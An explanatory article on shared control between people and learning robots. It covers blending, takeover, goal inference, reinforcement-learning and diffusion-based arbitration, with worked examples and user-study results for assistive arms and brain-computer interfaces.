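# Shared control between people and learning systems: how it works and what the evidence shows

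## What does it mean for a person and a learning system to share control?

Shared control is an arrangement in which a person and a machine jointly direct the behaviour of one system, such as a robot arm, a wheelchair, a car or a computer program. In a learning system, at least part of the machine's behaviour comes from data or practice rather than from rules written by an engineer. The sharing can happen during training, when the person's contribution shapes what the machine will later do by itself, or during use, when the two work on the task together. Engineers first developed such arrangements for robots in places people could not easily reach, especially space. Assistive robots are now the largest application. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues of 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024, found them in 49 papers, ahead of general object handling and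 medical robots.

### The parts of a learning system

A person has a wheelchair with a robot arm and a joystick, and wants a cup from the kitchen table. The system that steers the arm is the *learner*. Several times a second, it receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, which here consists of the camera picture, the angles of the arm's joints and the position of the joystick. It then outputs an *action*, here a small movement of the hand. The learner's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy as a function that gives each possible action in each state a probability, so in the same state a policy may move the hand left seven times in ten and forward the other three.

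In reinforcement learning, the learner improves its policy by trial and error. After each action it receives a number called the *reward*, which might be 1 when the cup reaches the user and 0 at every other step. The goal is a high total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, a cup that arrives 20 steps from now is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82.

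The *action value* is the expected total future reward if the learner takes a given action now and acts well afterwards. Suppose the hand is next to a full glass. Going round the glass delivers the cup in 20 steps, so its value is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Reaching across takes only 15 steps but knocks the glass over half the time, which ends the attempt with no reward. Its value is half of 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.43. Going round is the better action, even though neither movement earns any immediate reward.

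The learner has to estimate these values from experience. The part that estimates them is the *critic*, and the part that holds the policy is the *actor*. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems (2025)* describes how the critic's feedback improves the actor's choices. After each movement, the critic compares its old estimate with a better-informed one, which is the reward that just arrived plus the discounted estimate for the new situation. If the old estimate was 0.60 and the new one is 0.79, the movement went better than predicted, so the critic raises its estimate and the actor makes that movement more likely next time.

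Some learners have no critic or reward. In imitation learning, the learner copies a person's demonstrations. This can go wrong when a small error moves the arm into a position that none of the demonstrations covered. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (2025)* gives this weakness as a reason for having a person step in during training.

### Five ways of sharing

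The user and the arm can divide the work in several ways. One is *blending*, which merges the user's command and the policy's command into one movement at every step. For example, if the user pushes the joystick forward while the policy turns the hand towards the cup's handle, the hand turns as it moves forward. Designers of assistive robots mostly blend commands while the robot is in use, but blending also works in training. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran blended actions on a robot and then trained the policy on them.

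In a *takeover*, only one party steers at a time. The user watches the arm reach for the cup, sees it heading for the glass, grabs the joystick, and lets go once the hand is clear. Takeovers occur in training, where the system can learn from the correction, and in use, as when a driver takes the wheel from an automated car. The *gate* is the person or rule that decides when a takeover begins and ends. In human-gated systems the person decides, while in robot-gated systems the machine signals for help, typically when the policy is uncertain or the situation looks risky.

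A user can also influence the arm without steering it, by *judging or stopping* the learner. Pressing a button to rate a movement "good" or "bad" is part of training, because the rating affects only later behaviour. The user can block a movement during both training and use.

In *deferral*, the system passes a whole case to a person. If someone asks a robot arm for a clear glass cup that its camera picks up poorly, the arm might not start at all, and a carer would fetch the cup instead. A more common example is a program that reads X-rays and sends the doubtful ones to a radiologist. Deferral happens while the system is in use, although the rule that picks the cases may be learned during training.

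The remaining arrangement is *supervising a long task*. The user asks the system to clear the table and make tea, then checks on it from time to time, answers its questions and interrupts if something goes wrong. People work similarly with AI agents, which are programs that carry out long series of steps on a computer. This is mainly sharing in use, though the supervisor's corrections can later be used for training.

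### Who supplies the action

A short formula captures the turn-taking case. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, describe a robot under human correction as following a mixture of two policies. In simplified form:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = g\,\pi_h(a \mid s) + (1-g)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi'(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the robot executes action $a$ in state $s$, $\pi_h$ is the person's way of choosing actions, $\pi_\theta$ is the learner's policy, and $g$ is the probability that the person supplies the action. Suppose a vase stands in front of the cup. The person would certainly steer left of the vase, the learner's policy would go left half the time, and $g$ is 0.2. The hand then goes left with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6.

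In a takeover, $g$ is either 1, so that the person alone chooses, or 0, so that the policy alone does. Smith and colleagues write human-gated training this way, setting the gate to 1 while the person intervenes and 0 otherwise. Values between 0 and 1 are useful for predicting the behaviour of a person who has not yet decided whether to step in, and so for simulating people in experiments. In the full version by Teegavarapu and colleagues, $g$ depends on the robot's recent behaviour as well as the present state, because they found that people tend to step in once progress has stalled.

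Blending has a similar formula, but it takes a weighted average of the two *commands*, whereas the mixture picks one of them. If the user steers left of the vase, the policy steers right, and each has a weight of one half, the average sends the hand straight into the vase. A mixture with $g$ at one half always sends the hand to the left or to the right. The two schemes match only when either the user or the policy has all the weight. Smith and colleagues point out that blending becomes takeover when the policy's weight falls to zero during a correction.

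The other ways of sharing fit the formula less well. A person who only judges leaves $g$ at 0 and changes the policy instead. Deferral fixes $g$ at 0 or 1 for an entire case. A supervisor of a long task chooses the goals and leaves the actions to the machine, except when stepping in.

### Where the terms came from

The idea that a person could set goals for a partly independent machine goes back to 1967, when the engineers William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan proposed *supervisory control* for remote robots. They were trying to solve the problem of delay, which forces someone steering a distant arm directly to move it, wait for the picture to catch up, and move it again. If the arm can reach an intermediate goal by itself, the operator only has to set the goal and check the result.

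Hagenow and colleagues trace the term *shared control* to the early 1970s and to work on an "autonomous control subsystem" at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The machine in this work could already learn. *A Computer-Based Learning System for Remote Manipulator Control* (Freedy, Hull and colleagues, 1971) describes a computer that at first only recorded what the operator did with a remote arm. It used these observations to build a decision rule based on conditional probabilities, and it gradually took over the steering until the operator did little more than start and stop actions. In a pilot experiment, the computer made most of the decisions in a series of handling tasks after a fairly short training period.

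Later in the decade, Sheridan and a colleague, William Verplank, drew a distinction that still matters between sharing control, when "both human and computer are active at the same time", and trading control, when they take turns. Under these definitions, blending counts as sharing and takeover as trading.

The term *shared autonomy* appeared about twenty years after *shared control*, with ROTEX, a German robot that flew on the space shuttle Columbia in early 1993. Hirzinger, Heindl and colleagues (1992) used the term in the title of a paper on the project before the flight. The delay between a camera image and the resulting command could reach seven seconds, according to Dyna-Vision's *SpaceLab D2 on board Space Shuttle Orbiter ‘Columbia’ (1993)*, which was far too long for anyone on the ground to correct a slipping grip. The robot therefore used sensors in its gripper to make fine adjustments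 itself, while people gave the broader commands. Hirzinger (1993) reports in *ROTEX* that the robot, working partly under human control and partly by itself, opened and closed connector plugs, assembled structures from parts and caught a free-floating object.

Researchers disagree on whether "shared control" and "shared autonomy" mean different things. Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, use "shared control" when a person sets the robot's level of autonomy and "shared autonomy" when the robot adjusts it automatically. Hagenow and colleagues, including Selvaggio, use the terms interchangeably, arguing that the ideas are similar and the two literatures overlap.

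A more consequential disagreement is whether takeover counts as shared control. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, exclude it because the person and robot do not act at the same time. They also exclude decision support, where the machine only advises. Cimolino and Graham (2022), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, surveyed 55 systems and included takeover driving, with Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot as an example. Machine-learning researchers often include takeover too. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses "human-AI shared control" for a scheme in which a switch hands a car to the person during training. The narrow definition suits an engineer designing a motorized steering wheel. The wide one is more useful for weighing evidence, because the same problems, such as missed errors and fading skill, can arise whether the person steers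 continuously, takes over now and then, or only checks.

Several related terms classify systems in other ways. Full autonomy means that no person takes part while the machine works, even if people trained it. Supervisory control means that the person directs the machine's goals rather than its movements, and it overlaps with the supervision of long tasks. In debates about weapons and other high-stakes machines, "human in the loop" means that the machine cannot act until a person starts or approves the action, and "human on the loop" means that it acts unless a person stops it. (In machine learning, "human in the loop" often refers to almost any human help in building a model.) In those debates, both phrases describe the person's power to permit or stop an action, not how much the person shapes it. A robotic arm that moves only while the user holds the joystick has a person in the loop, whether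 the user's command determines nine tenths of the movement or one tenth.

### How to tell whether sharing works

A trial of shared control has to compare the person and machine together with some baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, define two standards. *Augmentation* means that the person and machine together do better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that they do better than either does alone.

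A user and a robot arm can achieve augmentation without synergy, as in this invented example. In 100 attempts each, the user alone delivers the cup 60 times, the arm alone 85 times, and the two together 75 times. This is augmentation because the pair delivers 15 more cups than the user alone, but it isn't synergy because the pair delivers 10 fewer than the arm alone. If the arm alone had delivered only 70, the pair's 75 would have been both augmentation and synergy.

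Augmentation can still be the right standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, as Vaccaro and colleagues accept, because the machine cannot then be used alone. Elsewhere, if a pair does worse than its better member, that is a reason to use that member alone. Many experiments cannot show whether this happens, because nobody measured the machine by itself. Abbink and colleagues concede that they and other groups had mostly compared shared control with manual control, an approach they call "rather self-confirming". Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) found that pairs on average beat people alone but did worse than the better of the person or machine working alone.

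Task scores also leave out the *burden on the person*. Two systems may both deliver 75 cups, but one may keep the person at the joystick for ten minutes and the other for two. Researchers measure burden by counting takeovers, timing how long the person steers, or asking people to rate it. The most common tool in the papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed was the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate things like mental demand, effort and frustration. The samples behind these ratings are small. The median was 10 participants among studies with more than two, and 41 of the 195 papers had fewer than two, which usually meant there was no formal user test.

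During training, the burden on the person can determine whether a method is practical. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems (2020)* describes a scheme in which a person blocked a learner's catastrophic actions until a second model had learned to imitate the blocking and could take over. The scheme worked in simple cases, but harder tasks needed more human intervention than it could sustain.

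## How is a person's command combined with the machine's?

When a user pushes the joystick one way and the policy proposes another, the arm can make only one movement. *Arbitration* is the rule that determines that movement. Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 32 blended the two inputs, 22 inferred the user's goal, 20 used reinforcement learning and 10 used generative models, and some papers combined several of these methods. Most arbitration formulas contain α, but its meaning varies between papers. Here it always means the machine's share of control, from 0 (the user has full control) to 1 (the machine does).

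### Taking a weighted average

The simplest rule averages the two commands. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, call it policy blending:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,u + \alpha\,r$$

Here $u$ is the user's command, $r$ is the robot's, and $a$ is the movement the arm makes. Suppose the user's command is 10 cm per second forward, and the robot's is 6 cm per second forward and 4 cm per second left. With α at 0.25, the arm moves 9 cm per second forward and 1 cm per second left.

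The designer still has to choose α, which can change from moment to moment. Dragan and Srinivasa made it depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction of which object the user wanted. They defined confidence as $c = \max(0,\ 1 - d/D)$, where $d$ is the distance left to the predicted object and $D$ is a distance beyond which confidence is zero. If $D$ is 40 cm, confidence is 0.25 at 30 cm from the object and 0.75 at 10 cm. They compared two ways of setting α from confidence. In the timid version, α rises with confidence but levels off below 1, so the user always keeps some control. In the aggressive version, the robot takes over as soon as confidence passes a minimum.

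Many older schemes are special cases of this formula. For example, when a robot takes over near the goal, α jumps from 0 to 1. But distance is a crude measure of confidence, since a hand on its way to the far cup may pass close to the near one. In a later paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded from a user study that α should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is.

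A bigger problem, seen earlier in the vase example, is that averaging two safe commands can cause a collision. Changing the weights rarely prevents it. Suppose the vase stands 20 cm ahead, and the hand has to be at least 8 cm to one side to clear it. The user's command is 20 cm per second forward and 10 to the left. The policy's is 20 forward and 10 to the right. Either command alone clears the vase by 2 cm. If the policy's command has weight α, the blend puts the hand 10 − 20α cm to the left of centre after one second, so it hits the vase unless one of the two commands has at least 90% of the weight.

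Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, traced the fault to the possible courses that the average leaves out. He proved that linear blending is a special case of a more general probabilistic rule, and that the rule reduces to blending only if the user and the robot each have just one likely course. The general rule keeps several possible courses for each and picks the most probable combination, counting combinations that agree as more probable. Suppose the robot's planner gives 0.55 to passing the vase on the right and 0.45 to passing on the left, while the user's joystick movements suggest left with probability 0.9. A disagreeing pair counts for a tenth as much as an agreeing one. Both going left scores 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.41. The robot going right while the user goes left scores 0.55 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.05, and both going right scores about the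 same. The hand therefore goes left, even though the planner favored right.

If engineers keep the average and add a collision guard to ignore dangerous commands from the user, the guard can also block safe ones. In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016), Trautman gives the example of a robot in a hallway full of people waiting for a lift. The operator hears the lift coming, knows that the crowd is about to clear, and steers straight ahead. The guard detects only a crowd in the way, so it overrides the operator, and the robot gets stuck at the edge of the hallway as people push past. This example and the others in the paper are thought experiments. Trautman's rule also needs a joint probability model of the operator, the robot and everything moving nearby, which nobody has in advance and engineers can only approximate. The flaw in averaging follows from arithmetic,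 but these examples can't show how often it causes trouble in practice.

### Inferring the goal and helping with all the candidates

Another approach is to work out what the user is trying to reach. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, gave the robot a list of possible goals and a model of how people steer towards each one. In the model, people mostly choose efficient inputs, and the probability of a series of inputs falls exponentially with its cost. Bayes' rule then turns the inputs so far into a *belief*, which is a probability for each goal:

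$$p(g \mid u_{1:t}) = \frac{p(g)\,\prod_{i} p(u_i \mid x_i, g)}{\sum_{g'} p(g')\,\prod_{i} p(u_i \mid x_i, g')}$$

Here $g$ is a goal, and $u_i$ and $x_i$ are the user's input and the robot's position at step $i$. Suppose two cups are equally likely goals at first. The user nudges the joystick slightly left, which has probability 0.6 if they want the left cup and 0.4 if they want the right one. The belief becomes 0.6 for the left cup and 0.4 for the right.

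The robot now chooses the action $a$ with the lowest expected cost over all the goals:

$$Q(b,a,u) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,a,u)$$

$Q_g$ is the total cost of taking the action and then heading optimally for goal $g$, and $b(g)$ is the belief in that goal. A lower $Q_g$ is better, whereas action values are better when higher. Suppose the cups are 40 cm ahead of the hand, one 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right, so each is 50 cm away. Let the cost be the distance remaining after the next 10 cm of movement.

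| Next movement | Distance to left cup (cm) | Distance to right cup (cm) | Expected distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Straight ahead | 42.4 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Towards the left cup | 40.0 | 48.2 | 43.3 |
| Towards the right cup | 48.2 | 40.0 | 44.9 |

Going straight ahead is the best of the four, because it brings the hand closer to both cups. Heading for the left cup becomes better only when the robot's belief that it is the goal passes about 0.7. A robot that could choose any direction would already angle a little to the left. So the robot can help while it is still unsure of the goal. But when the hand is directly between the cups, no movement helps with both, and the robot has to wait until the user's inputs favour one.

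The main alternative is to predict one goal and hold back help until the prediction is confident enough. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) reports a later experiment in which people steered a robot's fork towards bites of food on a plate. A predict-first method helped only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold. When bites are close together, reaching for any of them starts with much the same movements, so the robot can't tell from those movements which bite the person wants. A robot that hedges can start turning the fork and bringing it closer anyway, because those movements are useful for all of the nearby bites.

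Javdani and colleagues simplified the calculation in two ways to keep it fast. Planning perfectly under uncertainty takes too much computing, so their method acts as if the goal will become certain after the next step. As a result, the robot never moves just to test what the user wants. Users would probably find such movements annoying. When a goal can be reached in several ways, such as gripping a cup by the handle or the rim, the method uses the one it scores best.

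Only the user's inputs should update the belief. Some prediction methods take a shortcut and use only the hand's starting and current positions. This works when the person controls all the movement. Once the robot helps, its own movements carry the hand towards the goal it already favours, and the shortcut counts them as new evidence. Suppose the belief in the left cup is 0.6 and the robot drifts left. If the drift is counted as another nudge from the user, the belief rises to 0.69. After five such drifts it is 0.92, even if the user never touched the joystick. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by multiplying together only the probabilities of the user's inputs, so the belief doesn't change while the robot moves by itself.

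Even a correct update can't identify a goal missing from the list. Suppose the user reaches for a spoon, but the robot's list contains only the two cups. The movement fits both badly, with a probability of perhaps 0.001 for the left cup and 0.00001 for the right. Because Bayes' rule compares the cups only with each other, the belief in the left cup becomes 0.99. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem with a simulated arm. As the arm followed a path to an unlisted goal, the belief in one listed goal quickly went to 1, and a rule that set the weights from the belief would have left the user with no control.

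One remedy is to measure how well the best goal explains the user's movements in absolute terms. The system calculates a confidence β, which is high when the user's path is nearly as efficient as the ideal path to that goal. The user's share of control is the smaller of 1 and 1/β. At a β of 4 the user has a quarter of the control, and at any β below 1 all of it. If β is low for every listed goal, the system can ask for a few demonstrations and add the new goal to its list.

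A user who gets unexpected help may also not know which goal the robot has inferred, because the arm shows only the blended movement. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, kept goal inference and linear blending but let the user feel the robot's intended direction through the arm's resistance. When the robot is unsure of the goal, the resistance is $d_1 - d_2\cos\phi$, where φ is the angle between the user's push and the robot's intended direction. If $d_1$ is 5 and $d_2$ is 3, pushing in the robot's intended direction meets a resistance of 2, and pushing in the opposite direction meets 8. When the robot's confidence is above a threshold, the arm instead pulls gently towards the inferred goal.

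### Choosing the closest action that is good enough

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dispensed with the list of goals. Their learner discards the actions that its critic rates poorly and executes whichever remaining action is most like the user's command:

$$\text{keep } a \ \text{ if } \ Q'(a) \ge (1-\tau)\,\max_{a'} Q'(a'), \qquad Q'(a) = Q(a) - \min_{a'} Q(a')$$

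$Q$ is the action value, and τ (α in the paper) is a tolerance between 0 and 1 that serves as a cut-off, not a weight. At τ = 0 the machine executes its own best action, and at τ = 1 it executes whatever the user commands.

The rule was tested on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft with side thrusters and slows its fall with a main engine. Suppose the craft is falling too fast, and four of the game's six actions have raw values of −1, −3, −9 and −11. Subtracting the lowest value from each gives adjusted values of 10, 8, 2 and 0. With a tolerance of 0.3, the threshold is 0.7 times the highest adjusted value, or 7, so the actions with adjusted values of 10 and 8 remain.

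| Action | Adjusted value | Kept? | Parts matching the user's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left, engine on | 10 | Yes | 0 |
| Steer right, engine on | 8 | Yes | 1 |
| Steer right, engine off (the user's command) | 2 | No | 2 |
| Steer left, engine off | 0 | No | 1 |

The user's own command fails the test. Of the two actions that pass, steering right with the engine on is the one that shares the user's steering direction, so the craft still goes right but also slows down. Taking the action with the highest value would have sent it left. Without the subtraction, the rule would reject every action whenever all the values are negative. If the best action had a value of −1, for example, the threshold would be 0.7 × −1, or −0.7, and even that action would fail.

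Staying close to the user's command matters because people steer by watching what their last input did. If the machine keeps doing something else, they lose that feedback and their inputs get worse.

The learner isn't told where the player wants to land. It receives the player's current command along with the craft's position and speed, and it gets a large reward only if the craft lands in the right place. To earn that reward, its critic has to learn what the player's commands reveal about the intended landing site. No one has to specify the possible sites, the physics of the craft or a theory of how people play.

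This approach requires someone to supply a reward and a lot of practice. Practice with real people is slow, so designers often use a simulated user instead. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) object in *To the Noise and Back* that a poor substitute can produce a helper that doesn't suit real people. Results from Reddy and colleagues support the objection. One of their simulated pilots only pointed towards the landing site and ignored gravity. A helper trained with that pilot landed successfully in 46 of 100 games with it. When paired with the same pilot, a helper trained with a different one, whose only fault was slow reactions, never landed successfully.

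The best tolerance also varied, from 0 for the pilot that only pointed to about 0.5 for pilots that were slow or made random mistakes. The researchers picked 0.6 by judgement for real players of the game. In a second test, people flew a real drone, and the tolerance was 1 when they pressed a key and 0 when they didn't. At those settings, the user and the machine take turns, so the drone flights provide little evidence about how the rule works at tolerances between 0 and 1.

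### Weighting by agreement

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, went back to the weighted average but set α by how far the two commands agree. Their robot's policy is a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The rule doesn't look inside the network. It only compares the final command with the user's:

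$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

θ is the angle between the commands, each of which has six numbers, three for moving the hand and three for turning it. When the commands point the same way, the cosine is 1 and α is 0.998, so the policy has nearly all the control. At right angles the cosine is 0 and α is 0.5. When the commands are directly opposed, the cosine is −1 and α is 0.002, which leaves the user in charge. If the user lets go of the joystick, α is 1.

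Commands to open or close the gripper can't be averaged, so they follow a separate rule. The user can switch the gripper at any time, and on the real robot the policy can't undo the change for five seconds.

This form of blending reduces the hazard of averaging but doesn't remove it. In the vase example, the commands are 53 degrees apart, so the cosine is 0.6 and α is 0.97. The hand passes safely on the policy's side, although the user wanted to go the other way. If both commands swerve at 45 degrees, however, they are at right angles, α is exactly 0.5, and the hand goes straight into the vase. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They found that users could recover by pushing directly against the policy's movement, which gives them almost full control, but a user has to notice the problem in time.

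The cosine also leaves out how hard the user pushes and how reliable the policy is. *BlenDAgger* accounts for both by giving the person a larger share when the commands diverge, the person pushes hard, or the scene is unfamiliar. The system measures unfamiliarity as the distance from its internal encoding of the present scene to the tenth-closest encoding among its training examples. It also smooths the weights over time so that the person can adjust as control shifts. A more elaborate α isn't always better. In a user study by Zhou and colleagues, plain takeover succeeded more often than agreement weighting on the real robot, but less often in simulation.

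### Bringing the person into a generative policy

All the rules so far combine the user's command with a finished set of machine actions. Many recent policies build an action gradually, which lets a designer bring in the user earlier. A *diffusion* policy learns to remove random noise added to demonstrations. In use, it starts from pure noise and removes noise in steps until a plausible action remains. Diffusion and *flow matching*, a closely related method, can both represent several good actions at once. If half the demonstrations pass a vase on the left and half on the right, the policy will produce one of those paths and rarely the useless one between them.

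Yoneda and colleagues start the process from the user's command instead of pure noise. They add some noise to the command, and the policy then removes it. The fraction of the noising steps they apply, γ, sets the balance of control between the user and the policy. If the full process has 50 steps and γ is 0.4, they add 20 steps' worth of noise and then take 20 steps to remove it. The result roughly follows the user's command but is closer to what a demonstrator might have done. The command is unchanged at γ = 0 and has no effect on the result at γ = 1. The method needs demonstrations of good behaviour, but it doesn't need a list of goals, a reward or a model of the user.

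*RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a user guide a robot without steering it, by drawing a line on the camera picture, marking a point or giving a rough direction in words. A small separate model turns this input into a draft movement, and the robot's main policy refines the draft by partial noising, as in the method of Yoneda and colleagues. One drawing often covers more movement than the policy plans at a time, so γ rises with each new plan. For example, if γ starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.2 each time, the robot follows the drawing closely at first and is back under the policy's control by the fifth plan. Following the drawing closely at first matters because recovering from a failure may take a movement that the policy would never produce unaided.

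Zou and colleagues found that even a few cleaning steps could change the draft abruptly. So they run the cleaning process backwards from the draft to find noise that leads back to it, and mix in fresh random noise. With each of three policies, the robot moved in the direction the person had indicated in at least 97% of interventions. This did not guarantee that it finished the job. One policy followed every prompt, but its average progress on the three tasks was only 52% to 62%.

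Another method leaves the starting noise alone and nudges every step of the process. Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, treat the joystick command as an imprecise measurement of the action the user has in mind. Bayes' rule combines it with the actions that the policy considers likely:

$$p(a \mid u) \propto p(u \mid a)\,p(a)$$

$p(a)$ comes from the policy, and $p(u \mid a)$ describes how imprecise the joystick is. Setting the imprecision low gives the user more authority. The approach builds on Trautman's idea through *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), which applied probabilistic blending to navigation.

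An example shows how this differs from averaging. Suppose the policy gives equal probability to passing a vase on the left or the right at 10 cm per second, with a spread (standard deviation) of 2 around each speed. The user pushes left at only 4, and the designer has set the joystick's imprecision at 4. By Bayes' rule, the probability of going left rises from 50% to 98%, and the most likely speed is 8.8 cm per second to the left. If the policy had already selected the rightward motion, averaging its command equally with the user's would have moved the hand right at 3 cm per second, probably into the vase. Song and colleagues can't do this calculation exactly for a large network, so they use an approximation that is fast enough to run while the arm is moving.

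Partial noising worked badly in one case. The policy produces 32 numbers for each moment of movement, but the robot uses only eight. A joystick command can fill in only those eight, and filling the other 24 with random noise made the arm jerky. Nudging the whole generation process instead reduced a measure of jerkiness from 301 to 45, though this was only one task with one policy.

Some newer systems accept input about outcomes or goals instead of movements. *DynaGuide* (2025) uses a separate model to predict where a partly denoised action would lead, and steers each denoising step towards outcomes listed as wanted and away from those listed as unwanted. *I See What You Want* (2026) describes a system for tasks that a person begins by teleoperation. A model generates a description of the person's goal from the video so far, and this becomes the robot's instruction when it takes over. The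 system can infer goals that aren't on a fixed list, but the robot receives only one predicted goal instead of probabilities for several, so it can't hedge between two cups as the method of Javdani and colleagues does.

### What each rule has to know

The rules differ most in what a designer must supply to use them. In the table, "dynamics" means how actions change the robot and its surroundings.

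| Rule | Goals | Dynamics | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, Dragan and Srinivasa | A prediction of the one the user wants | None for the average itself, though the robot's planner may need them | None for the average itself, though predicting the goal may need a model |
| Expected cost over goals, Javdani and colleagues | A complete list, with the cost of reaching each | A known model | A model of how people steer towards each goal |
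| Closest good action, Reddy and colleagues | No list, but a reward for success | Learned through practice | Learned through practice with real or simulated users |
| Weighting by agreement, Zhou and colleagues | A written instruction for the policy | None beyond what the policy has learned | None |
| Partial noising, Yoneda and colleagues | Demonstrations that cover them | None beyond what the policy has learned | None, but someone must set γ |
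| Nudging each step, Song and colleagues | A spoken instruction for the policy | None beyond what the policy has learned | An estimate of how imprecise their commands are |

A method that needs less information can perform worse. Reddy and colleagues' learner did better when it was given a list of possible landing sites and a roughly correct model of the pilot than when it had to work everything out from raw commands. For a feeding robot that can see every bite on the plate, a list of goals is easy to make and useful. In a cluttered kitchen the list will be incomplete, and experiments by Zurek and colleagues show that an incomplete list can badly mislead a robot.

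The rules built on large pretrained policies seem to have the fewest requirements, but they depend on what the policy learned from its training data. Song and colleagues assume that the user's corrections resemble something the policy might have done. They report that small joystick corrections can't reliably redirect the policy when it has misinterpreted the instruction and is heading for the wrong object. They suggest that future systems should detect such conflicts and give the user full control.

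## Do people perform better with shared controls, and do they want them?

In most user studies, people complete more tasks with shared controls than by themselves. The size of the gain depends heavily on how well the person and the machine each do alone. Some people would rather keep control even when sharing it makes them faster.

### Steering a robot arm

Zhou and colleagues compared three arbitration rules for combining gamepad commands with those of the same pretrained policy: an even blend, weighting by agreement, and takeover. In simulation, fourteen able-bodied people put cups on plates and objects in drawers. Thirteen of them also used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup, watching through a webcam as a remote operator would. Each person tried each task three times with every method and didn't know which sharing rule was active.

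| Method | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Time the person steered, real arm | Workload, simulation | Workload, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0% | – | – |
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 34.5% | 100% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Even blend | 44.0% | 64.3% | 45.4% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Weighting by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% | 43.0% | 31.1 | 41.2 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 44.3% | 32.2 | 36.2 |

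Workload is the score on the NASA Task Load Index, which runs from 0 to 100, where lower is better. On the real arm, all three rules produced better results than either the person or the robot alone, so they achieved synergy as well as augmentation. Under each rule, the person steered for less than half the time.

The even blend did no better than teleoperation in simulation, and people found it slightly more work. One of the simulated tasks required the user to push against the policy's movement for a long time. If the user pushes left and the policy pushes right equally hard, the arm stays still under an even blend. Zhou and colleagues think this is probably why the blend didn't reduce workload, and it would also explain why users didn't succeed more often. The other two rules avoid the problem because they give nearly all the control to a user who pushes directly against the policy.

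Because the robot succeeded only 8.3% of the time on its own, shared control only had to outperform the person to beat the better of the two. The policy did so badly in simulation partly because the tasks came from a benchmark that deliberately alters familiar scenes, for example by swapping the positions of objects. The results therefore show that people can improve a weak policy, but they don't show whether people can improve a good one.

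Zhou and colleagues ran a smaller test in a simulated kitchen. The policy was already strong there, completing 19 of 30 chains of five subtasks by itself. The total rose to 23 when an expert shared control through agreement weighting, though a difference of four in 30 could easily be luck. The expert gave input on just 14% of the steps. With teleoperation, the total was only 14, even with three times the usual time limit.

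Experts also gained less from sharing than ordinary users did. On ten altered tasks in simulation, expert teleoperation succeeded 98.8% of the time, while the sharing rules succeeded between 92.6% and 97.4% of the time. But successful attempts took 11 to 13 seconds with sharing, compared with 46 seconds with teleoperation.

### Controlling a cursor and an arm with brain signals

Shared control should matter most when the user's commands are hard to read. A brain-computer interface turns recorded brain activity into movements of a cursor or a robot. Implants record clear signals but require surgery, while a cap of electrodes on the scalp is safe but records much noisier signals. In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) added two helper programs, or copilots, to an interface that uses a cap. They tested it with three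 people without paralysis and a man who could not move his legs. He steered the cursor by attempting to move his left leg, his right leg or both, or by keeping still.

In the cursor task, a copilot trained by reinforcement learning nudged the cursor towards one of eight targets around the centre of the screen, and the user had to hold it on the correct target for half a second. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports that, in the version published in 2025, the man hit targets at 3.9 times his unassisted rate and the others improved by a factor of 2.1. The short list of targets helps the copilot. Lee and colleagues say the system would work like an ordinary brain-computer interface for free drawing, which has no such list.

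The other copilot used a camera to find blocks and marked crosses on a table. It picked up a block when the user brought the robot's hand close to it, and put the block down when the hand came close to a cross. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the paralysed man moved four blocks to their assigned places in about six and a half minutes. He couldn't complete the task without the copilot.

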